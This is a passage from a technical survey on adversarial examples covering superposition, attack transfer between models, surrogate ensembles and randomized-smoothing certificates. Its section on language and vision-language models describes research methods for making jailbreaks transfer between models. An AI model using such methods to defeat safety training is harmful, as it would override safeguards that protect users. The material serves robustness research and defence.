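Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, but not that it is necessary. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Liv Gorton and Owen Lewis go further. They conclude that superposition is at least one cause, and they take seriously the possibility that it is the main one. Part of their argument is that superposition could also explain why adversarial changes look like noise, since they affect many unrelated features at once, and why adversarial training reduces accuracy, since a network without superposition can store fewer features.

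Gorton and Lewis used the toy network of Elhage and colleagues, with 100 features and 20 dimensions, in two of their three experiments. In one, they trained 30 networks on data of varying sparsity and attacked each with a single gradient step. Vulnerability generally rose with the number of features per dimension, but it dropped sharply where the features formed opposite pairs. Vulnerability therefore depends on how the features overlap as well as how many there are. Changing the sparsity also changes the test inputs, but Gorton and Lewis argue that this should hide the trend rather than create it.

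In the other toy experiment, they trained networks adversarially, with equal weight on ordinary and attacked inputs. At a given sparsity, these networks had fewer features per dimension than conventionally trained ones. In the pair they examined closely, the average overlap between features in the robust network was about half that in the conventional one. The robust networks were often more robust than their amount of superposition would predict, so reduced superposition cannot fully explain their robustness.

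For the experiment on real networks, Gorton and Lewis used ResNet18 networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet against ℓ2 attacks of different strengths. Nobody knows the true features of such networks, so Gorton and Lewis measured superposition indirectly by training sparse autoencoders, which learn a large dictionary of directions and try to rebuild a layer's activations from only a few of them at a time. More superposition should make this harder. With the same number of active directions, the autoencoders rebuilt the activations of more robust networks more accurately.

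They also counted how many dictionary directions were active on each image. In the network's last stage, PGD raised the average from 126 to 351, while the fast gradient sign method barely changed it. We would expect this if strong attacks activate many interfering features. But attacked images are also unlike anything in the autoencoder's training data, and an autoencoder may need more directions to describe any unfamiliar activation.

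Gorton and Lewis could think of no explanation for the lower reconstruction error other than reduced superposition. Another possible explanation is that robust networks have simpler activations. If most of the variation in activations lies in a few directions, a dictionary can reconstruct them well even when no features overlap.

### Evidence from full-size networks

Later work on a full-size language model with no inserted bottleneck supports that alternative. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, Elimadi (2026) further trained two copies of GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million parameters, on the same text. One copy trained normally, and the other also trained against PGD attacks on the vectors that represent its input words. The attacks raised the normal copy's loss by 1.64 and the robust copy's by 0.36. A sparse autoencoder's error was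 2.65% lower on the robust copy, and 26% fewer of the autoencoder's directions were active when that copy chose the right name to complete a sentence, a task both copies did almost perfectly. But adversarial training also concentrated the activations' variance in fewer directions, and more strongly as the attacks grew, so the lower error may come from that concentration rather than from smaller overlaps.

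Image classifiers do not always follow the predicted pattern. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, also trained sparse autoencoders, but counted features instead of measuring error. If pᵢ is feature i's share of the total activation, the effective number of features is

F = exp( −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ ),

and superposition is F divided by the number of neurons. A hundred equally active features give F = 100, and features that are rarely or weakly active add little. If superposition caused vulnerability, they reasoned, adversarial training should always reduce this number.

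Bereska and colleagues found that adversarial training of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 cut the effective number of features by up to half in the early layers but multiplied it by up to four in the deep ones. The increase disappeared when they made the network a quarter as wide. On simpler images, adversarial training as much as doubled the number of features in networks distinguishing two classes, but reduced it by up to 60% in networks distinguishing ten. They concluded that adversarial training adds features when the network has spare capacity and removes them when it does not. The ResNet-18 that Gorton and Lewis studied could have lacked spare capacity, because ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so the two studies need not conflict.

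The count of features in use depends on the autoencoder's settings and does not measure how much the features' directions overlap. A network could store more features and still be more robust if their arrangement made it hard for an attacker to combine their effects. The result is strong evidence against the rule that robust networks always have less superposition, but not against every role for interference.

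### Cause or companion

Where superposition does fall, this may be a by-product of adversarial training. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) built a toy dataset with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, using the weak ones to represent the non-robust features of Ilyas and colleagues. Adversarial training made the network drop exactly the 70 weak features at all four sparsity levels tested, while ordinary training dropped none at two of those levels. On this account, the network first drops features that an attacker can easily overwrite, and superposition falls because it has fewer features left to store.

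The experiment's design made that outcome likely, because the weak features never exceeded 0.2, while the attack, set at 10% of the average input length, could change an input by roughly 1. No network could have preserved the weak features under that attack. The network also had to rebuild its inputs rather than predict a label, so the experiment did not test whether the dropped features were useful in Ilyas and colleagues' sense.

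Testing whether superposition causes adversarial vulnerability or only accompanies it requires reducing superposition directly and then measuring robustness. The toy experiments did this and found a large effect. Gorton and Lewis had no way to do it in a real network. The bottleneck experiments of Stevinson and colleagues come closest to such a test. They measured CIFAR-10 transformers under an ℓ∞ attack of 2/255, a quarter of the usual limit.

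| Bottleneck dimensions | Average overlap between class directions | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

Widening the bottleneck reduced the overlap to a fifth but hardly changed accuracy under attack. As a share of accuracy on unaltered images, it fell from 20% to 15%. Stevinson and colleagues use these figures to argue that the vulnerability is not just a lack of capacity, because accuracy on blurred and noisy images rose from 50.2% to 77.2% as the bottleneck widened. The figures count at least as much against the idea that overlap between class directions makes these networks vulnerable to attack.

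Superposition in earlier layers could still cause the vulnerability, since the bottleneck changed only the last layer. Bereska and colleagues propose building networks whose architecture limits superposition in every layer and then attacking them. But superposition cannot explain every adversarial example, because Goodfellow and colleagues fooled a linear classifier, which has no hidden layer in which to pack features.

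## Why an attack made on one model works on another

Two models might share adversarial examples because they learned similar weights, rely on the same non-robust features, or arrange overlapping features in the same way. Small experiments in earlier sections supported each explanation. Larger studies have measured which models share attacks and how often, and researchers have proposed several theories to predict the pattern.

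### How often attacks transfer

In 2016, Nicolas Papernot, Patrick McDaniel and Ian Goodfellow found that attacks also transfer between neural networks, logistic regression, support vector machines, decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers, though far more often between some pairs than others. In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018), Demontis, Melis and colleagues made a similar comparison in which the attacker never queried the target. They trained the surrogate models to distinguish 8s from 9s using 5,900 MNIST digits that were not in the target's training data. Strongly regularized surrogates worked about as well when trained on only a fifth of those digits.

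Random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, have no gradient for an attacker to follow, yet attacks computed on other models fooled them easily. One tree classified a digit as an 8 if a certain pixel was brighter than 0.002, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the attack raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028, past that threshold. On Android malware, where the attacker could change only a few features of each program, random forests were much harder to fool.

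*Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) reports that between a few per cent and almost 100% of attacks transfer, depending on the models and the data. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, show that the method of attack matters just as much. They used dozens of published methods to attack 1,000 ImageNet images under the same conditions, with a ResNet-50 as the surrogate. Each pixel value could change by up to 16/255, four times the usual ImageNet limit. The table gives the percentage of altered images that each network misclassified. ViT and Swin are vision transformers, and the other networks are convolutional.

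| Attack on ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 49.2 | 54.6 | 32.8 | 11.9 | 19.4 |
| Ten steps | 99.6 | 36.5 | 17.7 | 7.5 | 15.7 |
| Ten steps with momentum | 99.9 | 57.9 | 37.4 | 14.5 | 28.1 |
| Search for flat peaks of the loss (MEF) | 99.3 | 95.3 | 91.4 | 68.4 | 88.3 |
| Random transformations and perturbations (OPS) | 99.8 | 98.8 | 98.7 | 90.6 | 96.3 |

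Taking ten steps instead of one doubles the success rate on the surrogate but lowers it on every other network. The extra steps exploit details that only the surrogate has, much as a model can overfit its training data. The more successful methods all make such details harder to exploit. Momentum averages the gradient over successive steps, MEF looks for perturbations whose neighbours also cause a high loss, and OPS requires the perturbation to fool the surrogate under many random changes.

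### Problems with the measurements

Wang and colleagues found that many papers compared their methods with weak or unsuitable alternatives. Two later methods that adapt the step size had average success rates of 36.3% and 39.9%, while an older one that smooths the gradient over nearby images reached 52.7%. Some studies also tested perturbed images without first saving them to a file. A real attacker usually has to save the image, which rounds every pixel value to one of 256 levels.

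The benchmark overstates how well attacks transfer because its success rate counts every misclassified image, including those the target would have got wrong without an attack. Even the weakest attacks scored about 40% against an adversarially trained network, so most of that figure is probably the network's error rate on unaltered images.

Researchers disagree about whether published results exaggerate the threat from transfer attacks. Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting*, argue that they do, because many supposedly black-box attacks use the target's training data or depend on knowing how many classes it has. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) argues that published results understate the threat, because the usual tests allow only undefended surrogates. Letting the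 attacker choose a defended surrogate multiplied the expected loss of accuracy by 3.73 on CIFAR-10 and by 2.15 on ImageNet. Both criticisms can be right, because the first concerns what the attacker knows about the target and the second concerns which surrogates the attacker can use.

### Attacks that aim at a particular class

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack has to produce one chosen wrong class. In 2017, Yanpei Liu and colleagues reported that untargeted attacks transferred easily between large ImageNet networks, but that targeted attacks almost never produced the chosen class on a new network. Two models can have decision boundaries at similar distances from an image but different classes on the far side, so an attack that crosses both boundaries can make both models wrong without producing the chosen class on the second.

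Liu and colleagues made many targeted attacks transfer by computing them on several surrogates at once. Wang and colleagues tested this method with four convolutional surrogates. The untargeted version fooled four vision transformers on 32% to 68% of images, but the targeted version produced the chosen class on less than 1%. Their benchmark lists an average success rate of 26.2% for the targeted version because its averages include the surrogates. Newer methods do much better. One learns which image transformations to combine, and with only a ResNet-50 as the surrogate, it produced the chosen class on 41.5% of images for ViT and 84.3% for Swin.

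### Directions that models share

In 2017, Seyed-Mohsen Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that adding a single perturbation to natural images could make a network misclassify most of them. These "universal" perturbations, as they called them, also fooled other networks. Some directions must therefore lead across the decision boundary from many different images, and different networks must share some of those directions.

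Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, counted the shared directions for individual images. Their method looks for many perturbations at right angles to one another that all cause errors. Let u be the direction of the loss gradient, with length 1, and suppose that an error requires a fraction α of the largest increase in loss that the budget allows. To first order, a perturbation in direction rᵢ, also of length 1, causes an error if

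u · rᵢ ≥ α.

For perpendicular directions, the squares of these products add up to at most 1. If k such directions all work, each product is at least α, so kα² ≤ 1 and k can be at most 1/α². Tramèr and colleagues prove that this maximum can always be reached, after rounding down to a whole number and capping it at the dimension of the input. For example, if causing an error takes a fifth of the available increase, then α = 1/5 and there are 25 such directions.

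For two fully connected networks trained on MNIST, with perturbations of ℓ2 length 5, the surrogate had an average of 44 such directions, about 25 of which also fooled the target. Random mixtures of the directions, scaled to the same length, fooled the surrogate 99% of the time and the target 89%. For two convolutional networks, the averages were only 15 and 2.2, so the often-quoted figure of 25 shared dimensions applies only to the fully connected pair.

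The number of directions also depends heavily on the budget: by the formula, halving the budget divides the number by four. A length of 5 is large for MNIST because, for logistic regression, the boundary was only about 4 away along the line from a digit to its nearest neighbour in another class.

Tramèr and colleagues then measured how far apart different models' boundaries were. In the direction of an attack, a conventional network's boundary was on average 1.64 from the input, and a second network's boundary was only 0.32 from the first. The gap was 0.63 when the second network had adversarial training. An attack of length 5 easily crosses all of these boundaries, which explains why perturbations that go well past the surrogate's boundary transfer better than the smallest ones that fool it.

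An attack can work even without a surrogate model. The researchers moved pictures of 3s and 7s a distance of 4 towards the opposite class, along the line between the two classes' averages. Accuracy fell from 98.2% to 39% for a linear classifier, from 99.3% to 43% for a fully connected network and from 99.9% to 76% for a convolutional one. So part of what these models share comes directly from the data.

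But an attack made on one vulnerable model does not always work on another. Tramèr and colleagues added a signal to two central pixels in images of 3s and 7s, giving the pixels opposite signs in 3s and the same sign in 7s. Neither pixel alone predicts the class, so a linear classifier cannot use the signal, but a quadratic classifier can because it can multiply the two values. Before the change, attacks had transferred between the two models more than 60% of the time. Afterwards, both models were still easy to fool, but attacks made on one no longer worked on the other. The account based on shared non-robust features predicts this result, because the two models now depended on different patterns.

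### Gradient alignment

Demontis and colleagues derived a simple estimate of how much harm a transferred attack does. At a given input, let ĝ be the gradient of the surrogate's loss and g the gradient of the target's. With an ℓ2 budget of ε, the best first-order attack on the surrogate is

δ = ε ĝ / ‖ĝ‖.

To first order, this change raises the target's loss by

δ · g = ε (ĝ · g) / ‖ĝ‖ = ε ‖g‖ cos θ,

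where θ is the angle between the two gradients. A white-box attack would point along g and raise the loss by ε‖g‖. The cosine is therefore the fraction of the white-box damage that survives the transfer. The length of the surrogate's gradient makes no difference.

An attack can transfer even when the surrogate's gradient has only a small cosine with the target's. In 3,072 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.018 with the target's gradient. If the surrogate's gradient has a cosine of 0.2, its attack does about eleven times as much harm as random noise of the same length, though only a fifth as much as a white-box attack. If the approximation holds, a perturbation five times as large does as much harm as the white-box attack. This helps explain why transfer studies often allow large perturbations.

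The ℓ∞ version depends on how often the signs of the two gradients agree. Suppose they agree on inputs that account for 60% of the sum of the absolute values in g. The attack's changes to those inputs raise the target's loss and its changes to the rest lower it, so the attack keeps 60% − 40% = 20% of the white-box effect.

The experiments on digits and malware supported both factors in the formula. For each learning method that has gradients, the less regularized version had larger gradients and was easier to attack. The cosine between the surrogate's and target's gradients correlated with how much of the attack's damage transferred. However, gradient size predicted vulnerability poorly across methods. A weakly regularized logistic classifier had the largest gradients but was not the most vulnerable model.

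The formula does not explain why a ten-step attack transfers worse than a one-step attack, since both start from the same gradient. To explain this, Demontis and colleagues introduced a third quantity, the variance of the surrogate's loss at the attacked input when the surrogate is retrained on different samples. If the variance is high, the attack may have reached a peak in the loss that exists only in that surrogate. Strongly regularized surrogates had lower variance, and their attacks transferred better on average. The formula also does not explain why gradients align, and an attacker without access to the target's internals cannot measure the cosine.

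### Ensembles of surrogates

If an attack can overfit one surrogate, using more surrogates should help. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*, treat surrogates as a random sample of the models that training could produce. Let L(x) be the average loss over all those models and L_N(x) the average over the attacker's N surrogates. The attacker finds an x that maximizes L_N, but the input that transfers best, x*, maximizes L. The transferability error is the difference L(x*) − L(x), which equals

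[L(x*) − L_N(x*)] + [L_N(x*) − L_N(x)] + [L_N(x) − L(x)].

The middle term cannot be positive, because x maximizes L_N. The error is therefore at most twice the largest gap between L and L_N. This is the usual generalization argument, with models in place of training examples and the attacked image in place of the model.

Yao and colleagues bound this gap by two terms that shrink like 1/√N, where N is the number of surrogates, if everything else stays the same. One term also grows with the size of the surrogates' weights, and the other with how strongly the surrogates depend on one another. Identical copies of one surrogate add no information, and the theorem does not cover them.

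For a squared loss, they also split the average loss into two parts:

L(x) = (average prediction − y)² + variance of the predictions.

They conclude that an attacker should choose surrogates that are easy to fool and different from one another. But a high average loss does not mean the attack fools many models. Suppose the loss is squared error, the correct label is 1, and a negative output counts as a mistake. If every model outputs −0.5, the average loss is 2.25 and all the models are wrong. If half output −2 and half output 1, the average prediction is the same and the average loss doubles to 4.5, but only half the models are wrong.

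Yao and colleagues trained 54 small networks and used up to 18 of them at a time to attack a separate ResNet-18. Attacks made on larger ensembles fooled it more often on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. The variance hardly mattered in these experiments. On CIFAR-10, it was about 100 times smaller than the other part of the loss and sometimes fell as the ensemble grew.

Wang and colleagues' benchmark shows a similar benefit for untargeted attacks. In attacks with momentum, using four convolutional surrogates instead of one raised the success rate from 14.5% to 32.2% on ViT and from 28.1% to 65.3% on Swin. The basic theorem does not strictly apply here, because it assumes the surrogates and the target come from the same family of models.

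### The manifold attack model

In a separate study, Papernot and colleagues found that attacks can transfer even from an inaccurate surrogate. This is puzzling if transfer depends on the two models having similar boundaries between classes. Chen and Liu (2023), in *A Theory of Transfer-Based Black-Box Attacks*, explain it by supposing that a classifier learns two separate things, which classes lie where and what shape the data have. For two classes, they write the classifier as a product,

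f(x) = f_b(x) · φ(x).

The sign of f_b shows which class's learned examples are closer to x. The second factor depends on the distance D(x) from x to the data manifold:

φ(x) = (r − D(x)) / (r + D(x)).

This factor is 1 on the manifold, falls to zero at distance r and is negative beyond that distance. An input moved farther than r from the manifold therefore gets the opposite answer.

Suppose that the surrogate and the target share φ but have learned different versions of f_b. The classes are far enough apart that a small attack near the surrogate's learned examples cannot change the sign of f_b, so it can succeed only by making φ negative. A negative φ also reverses the target's answer, even if the surrogate has learned the classes badly elsewhere.

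Under this model, some transfer attacks may fail because the manifold bends sharply. A step away from one part of it may then lead towards another part, and φ may never become negative. Chen and Liu prove that an off-manifold adversarial example exists at every image if the manifold bends only slightly over distances of about r.

The shared factor φ is an assumption, however, and it implies that random noise longer than r would fool a classifier about as well as an attack, because almost any random change to a point on a low-dimensional manifold moves it away from the data. Real networks resist such noise. The result is also weaker for ReLU networks that approximate these classifiers, where it shows only that the attack reduces the target's confidence, not that it changes the answer.

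### Surrogates with some adversarial training

Adversarial training makes a network harder to attack, but it can also make the network a better surrogate. In *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) computed targeted attacks on ResNet-50 networks trained to resist ℓ2 perturbations of different sizes. The table shows the percentage of attacks that made each target network classify the image as the attacker's chosen class, when the attack could change each pixel value by up to 16/255.

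| Target | Ordinary surrogate | Trained at ε = 0.1 | Trained at ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 40.0 | 78.8 | 62.4 |
| Inception-v3 | 43.6 | 73.1 | 55.0 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 39.6 | 68.9 | 53.6 |
| ViT | 3.9 | 33.4 | 36.0 |
| CLIP | 0.4 | 11.2 | 26.7 |

The non-robust features account fits this pattern. An ordinary network uses many fragile patterns, some of which other networks ignore. A little adversarial training removes the most fragile ones, so an attack has to reverse patterns that more networks share. Stronger training also removes patterns that conventional targets still use, so attacks transfer less well to them. In Springer and colleagues' experiments, attacks that imitated another image's internal features also transferred best from slightly robust networks. The best amount of adversarial training depends on the target, since CLIP and ViT were easier to fool with attacks made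 on the more robust surrogate.

Attacks on adversarially trained targets succeeded substantially more often when the surrogate was more robust. This agrees with Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, in which attacks made on a robust surrogate lowered their robust network's accuracy far more than attacks made on a conventional one. The gradient formula is compatible with these results, but using it to predict them requires measuring the gradients of each surrogate and target.

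### Attacks on representations

An attacker with access to a model's internals can also change the model's representation of an input (the activations in a hidden layer) instead of the input itself. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) argues that such attacks usually do not transfer, even between models that behave identically.

Suppose the first model turns an input x into a list of H activations, φ(x), and then computes

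f(x) = w · φ(x).

The second model rotates the activations and compensates with rotated weights. For a rotation matrix Q, it uses Q⁻¹φ(x) and Qᵀw, so its output is

(Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹φ(x)) = w · φ(x).

The two models give the same output for every input. Any attack on the input therefore has exactly the same effect on both.

Now add a change δ to the hidden activations. The first model's output moves by w · δ and the second's by w · (Qδ). The most effective ℓ2 attack on the first model points along w, so the fraction of its effect that remains on the second is

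R = w · (Qw) / ‖w‖² = cos θ,

where θ is the angle between w and its rotated copy. If the rotation is random, R is equally likely to be positive or negative, so half the time the attack moves the second model's output the wrong way. The average size of R is about

√(2 / (πH)),

or 3.5% for H = 512. This falls only like 1/√H, but the chance of a large effect falls exponentially with H. With 512 activations, the probability that R is at least 0.2 in either direction is below one in 10,000.

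Gupta and colleagues tested this with ten CIFAR-10 networks that had the same architecture but different random starting weights. They computed universal perturbations that made a network classify pictures of one class as another. Perturbations to the images worked about as well on new networks as on the ones they came from, or slightly worse. Perturbations to hidden layers rarely transferred, except sometimes in the first layer, where the networks' representations may have had less chance to diverge. Attacking up to seven networks at once did not improve transfer, although it did in Yao and colleagues' experiments. The limit on how much each value could change ranged from 0.25 to 1.0, so the changes to the images may have been easy to see.

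### Language and vision-language models

Jailbreaks are the corresponding attacks on language models: inputs that make a model produce content it has been trained to refuse. Earlier researchers had found text that jailbroke one model and also worked on others. Gupta and colleagues instead optimized lists of numbers that go directly into a model in place of words. These often worked on the model they were optimized on but had little effect on independently developed models with representations of the same size.

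The attacks did transfer among 13 closely related models, made by training Llama 3 3B further on three datasets and saving it at several stages. The representations of these models had an average cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independently developed models. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) was above 0.99 for the related models but also reached 0.99 for some independent ones. Rotating a representation does not change CKA, so a high value does not guarantee that the directions match. Transfer between models whose directions match fits the rotation argument, but the related models also behave alike in other ways, and the comparison does not show whether the matching directions or these other similarities caused the transfer.

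Text jailbreaks can transfer between vision-language models, which take both pictures and text, although these models had seemed to be an exception. In 2024, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues and Javier Rando and colleagues separately found that image jailbreaks did not transfer between them, even when optimized on eight models at once. Gupta and colleagues instead optimized text on two models at a time and tried it on 14 others, where success ranged from 0% to 100%. Success tended to be higher on models built on the same language model, while sharing an image encoder made little difference.

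Gupta and colleagues' explanation is that an image acts on the language model much like a change to its internal representation. In the models they studied, an encoder turns the image into numbers, and a projector converts those numbers into a form the language model can use. Each projector does this differently. When they optimized the projector's output directly instead of the image, the attacks transferred.

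The rotation argument only partly explains this case. An image is an input, so two models that computed the same function would share every image attack, even if their projectors differed. The failures therefore show that the models respond differently to the same altered image, beyond any difference in internal coordinates. The successful attacks also don't fit well with the idea that transfer requires matching representations, because no two models had similar representations immediately after the projector. Gupta and colleagues attribute the successes to similarities inside the language models.

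Some image attacks on vision-language models do transfer. Springer and colleagues' perturbations made CLIP, which links images to text, choose a particular wrong label. Wang and colleagues' review describes combined image and text attacks that transfer to unseen models. An attack that changes what a picture appears to show may transfer more easily than one that has to override a language model's safety training.

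### Whether people respond to the same perturbations

If attacks transfer between models because the models learn the same patterns from natural images, people might respond to those patterns too. In 2018, Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues tested this with perturbations that transferred strongly between vision models. They showed people altered images for less than a tenth of a second and asked them to choose between two classes. The perturbations made people more likely to choose the attack's target class.

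In a 2023 study with no time limit, Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues showed people two altered versions of the same picture and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. People chose the version that had been altered to make a network more likely to label it "cat" more often than chance would predict, even when no pixel value had changed by more than 2 on the 0–255 scale. The researchers concluded that people and networks are both sensitive to certain statistical patterns in natural images.

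These results support the view that some adversarial perturbations contain patterns from real images. They do not show that people are as vulnerable as networks, because people showed only a small preference between two nearly identical pictures, while a network can classify an elephant as a clock with high confidence. The gradient formula cannot be tested on people, because nobody can measure a person's gradient.

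### Watermarks, defences and transferable attacks

In 2024, Grzegorz Głuch and colleagues proved that, with suitable limits on computing time, every learning task has at least one of a watermark, a defence against adversarial inputs, or a transferable attack. A watermark here is a set of hidden test inputs that lets a model's owner recognize a stolen copy.

A simplified version of the reasoning starts with an owner who releases a model and then sends test inputs that look ordinary. There are three possibilities:

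- Someone who has the model can answer the inputs correctly or detect that they are unusual. That person has a defence.
- The inputs fool anyone who relies on the released model, but someone who trains a new model from scratch can answer them. The inputs then work as a watermark, because wrong answers reveal a copy.
- The inputs fool even those who train their own models. They are then a transferable attack.

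The researchers used cryptography to construct a task for which a transferable attack exists, so the third possibility cannot be left out. They also proved that a defence always exists for tasks of limited complexity, as measured by the VC dimension.

"Transferable attack" has a stronger meaning here than in the experiments. The attack must fool every efficient opponent with inputs that nobody can efficiently distinguish from ordinary data, and these inputs need not be small changes to existing images. The theorem therefore can't be used to predict how often a perturbation made on a ResNet-50 will fool a vision transformer.

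## Randomized smoothing, a guarantee from averaging over noise

A certificate can rule out attacks that have not been invented yet, which testing against known attacks cannot do. The certificate based on a network's margin is useless for ordinary networks, whose Lipschitz constants are too large. Randomized smoothing avoids this problem by building a second classifier from the network's predictions on many noisy copies of the input. The second classifier's class probabilities change slowly as the input changes, even where the network's predictions change abruptly.

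Mathias Lecuyer and colleagues proved the first guarantee of this kind, and Bai Li and colleagues improved it. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) then gave the largest radius that the method can guarantee with Gaussian noise.

### The smoothed classifier and its radius

Let f be any classifier, called the base classifier. The smoothed classifier g gives the answer that f gives most often when the input is noisy:

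g(x) = the class c that maximizes P( f(x + z) = c ),

where z is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every input value. Let A be the most likely class, with probability pA, and let pB be the probability of the runner-up. Then g gives the answer A for every input within an ℓ2 distance of

R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB) ),

where Φ⁻¹ is again the inverse of the normal distribution function. The proof looks for the base classifier that would suffer most from a given change δ:

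1. Many base classifiers answer A on a share pA of the noisy copies of x. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from statistics, the one that loses the most votes for A when x moves by δ has a flat boundary at right angles to δ.
2. That boundary lies σΦ⁻¹(pA) from x. Moving x by δ brings it ‖δ‖ closer, so the share of votes for A falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ).
3. By the same argument, the runner-up's share rises to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + ‖δ‖/σ).
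4. A stays ahead as long as the first share is larger than the second, which is true whenever ‖δ‖ < R.

Suppose σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1. Since Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.64. A change of length 0.3 could lower A's share from 90% to 75%, and one of length 0.64 could lower it to 50%.

This guarantee is another form of the margin certificate. Averaging over the noise gives Φ⁻¹ of a class's probability a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ, however large the base network's own constant is. The difference between two such scores then has a constant of at most 2/σ, and dividing the margin by 2/σ gives R.

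Cohen and colleagues also proved that no larger radius can be guaranteed from pA and pB alone, because for any longer change to the input, some base classifier with the same probabilities makes g switch its answer. A particular network may still be more robust than its certificate shows. In one of their examples, g gives the same answer everywhere, yet the certified radius can be arbitrarily close to zero.

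### Sampling, confidence and abstention

Nobody can calculate pA exactly for a neural network, so the certificate relies on sampling:

1. Run f on 100 noisy copies of the input and take the most common answer as the candidate class.
2. Run f on 100,000 new noisy copies and count the votes for that class.
3. Calculate a lower bound on pA that is correct with probability at least 99.9%.
4. If the bound is above ½, return the class with the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound), which treats all the remaining probability as belonging to the runner-up. Otherwise, abstain.

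If the candidate gets 90,000 of the 100,000 votes, the bound is about 0.897 and the radius in the example falls from 0.64 to 0.63. Unlike a guarantee computed from a network's weights, this one has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong for each input.

Sampling also limits the certified radius. Even if all 100,000 runs agree, the lower bound on the top class's probability is only 0.99993, so the radius cannot exceed about 3.8σ. With 10,000 runs the limit is 3.2σ. Extra runs help very little, and certifying a much larger radius requires more noise.

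Certifying one ImageNet picture took 110 seconds on a 2018 graphics card. Classifying one without certifying it took 0.15 seconds with 100 runs, and the smoothed classifier was right on 65% of pictures and abstained on 12%. An attacker can still make the system abstain often, because a change slightly shorter than R can make the vote very close.

### More noise, less accuracy

A larger σ gives a larger radius for the same probabilities, but the extra noise hides more of the picture. Cohen and colleagues trained each base classifier, a ResNet-50, on pictures with the same amount of noise they later used for smoothing. The table gives certified accuracy, in per cent, on 500 ImageNet pictures. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and accuracy at radius 0 is accuracy on unaltered pictures.

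| Noise σ | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67 | 49 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 57 | 46 | 37 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 44 | 38 | 33 | 19 | 12 |

The zeros come from the limit of 3.8σ, which is 0.95 for σ = 0.25 and 1.9 for σ = 0.5. No noise level is best at every radius. An operator who wants a guarantee at radius 2 has to accept 44% accuracy on ordinary pictures instead of 67%.

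These results were a large advance, since Lecuyer and colleagues' method had certified 16% at radius 0.5. But the radii are small. A change of length 1.0 could turn one pixel value from black to white, or change 1,000 values by 8 brightness levels each. At σ = 0.5, the noise added to an ImageNet picture has a length of about 194, some 300 times the radius of 0.64 in the example.

### What the radius means for ℓ∞ attacks

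Changing each of d values by ε makes a change of ℓ2 length ε√d, so an ℓ2 radius of R guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of R/√d. An ImageNet input has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, so √d ≈ 388. The ℓ2 radius of 0.64 therefore guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only 0.64/388 ≈ 0.0017, or 0.42/255, about a tenth of the usual ImageNet limit of 4/255.

Covering 4/255 in this way would take an ℓ2 radius of 6.1. With σ = 0.5, the base classifier could misclassify at most about two in 10³⁴ noisy copies, and no feasible number of runs could confirm that. Even if 100,000 runs all agreed, certifying this radius would require a σ of at least 1.6, which is more than the range from black to white.

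Cohen and colleagues suspected that other kinds of noise might give similar guarantees for other norms. This was true for ℓ1, which adds up the sizes of all the changes. Yang, Duan and colleagues showed in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) that the best noise for ℓ1 has a distribution shaped like a cube. With uniform noise, they certified 49% of ImageNet pictures at an ℓ1 radius of 1, compared with 40% for the Laplace noise used in earlier work. For ℓ∞, three papers published in February 2020 proved that no choice of noise avoids the factor of √d.

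### Why other noise does not help

*Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) gives the simplest of the three proofs. It assumes that the noise in each value is drawn independently from the same symmetric, continuous distribution with standard deviation σ. Suppose the base classifier uses only the sum of all d values. As in the linear explanation, random noise mostly cancels, changing the sum by about σ√d, while an attacker who raises every value by ε changes it by εd. An ε of order σ/√d is therefore enough to change the answer, and a certificate based only on the class probabilities has to allow for such a base classifier.

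The precise limit on the ℓ∞ radius is

(σ / (2√2 · √d)) · ( 1/√(1 − pA) + 1/√pB ).

In the example, replacing Gaussian noise with another distribution of this kind could therefore raise the guarantee from 0.42/255 to at most 0.73/255. A guarantee of 4/255 with the same probabilities would require a σ of at least 2.7.

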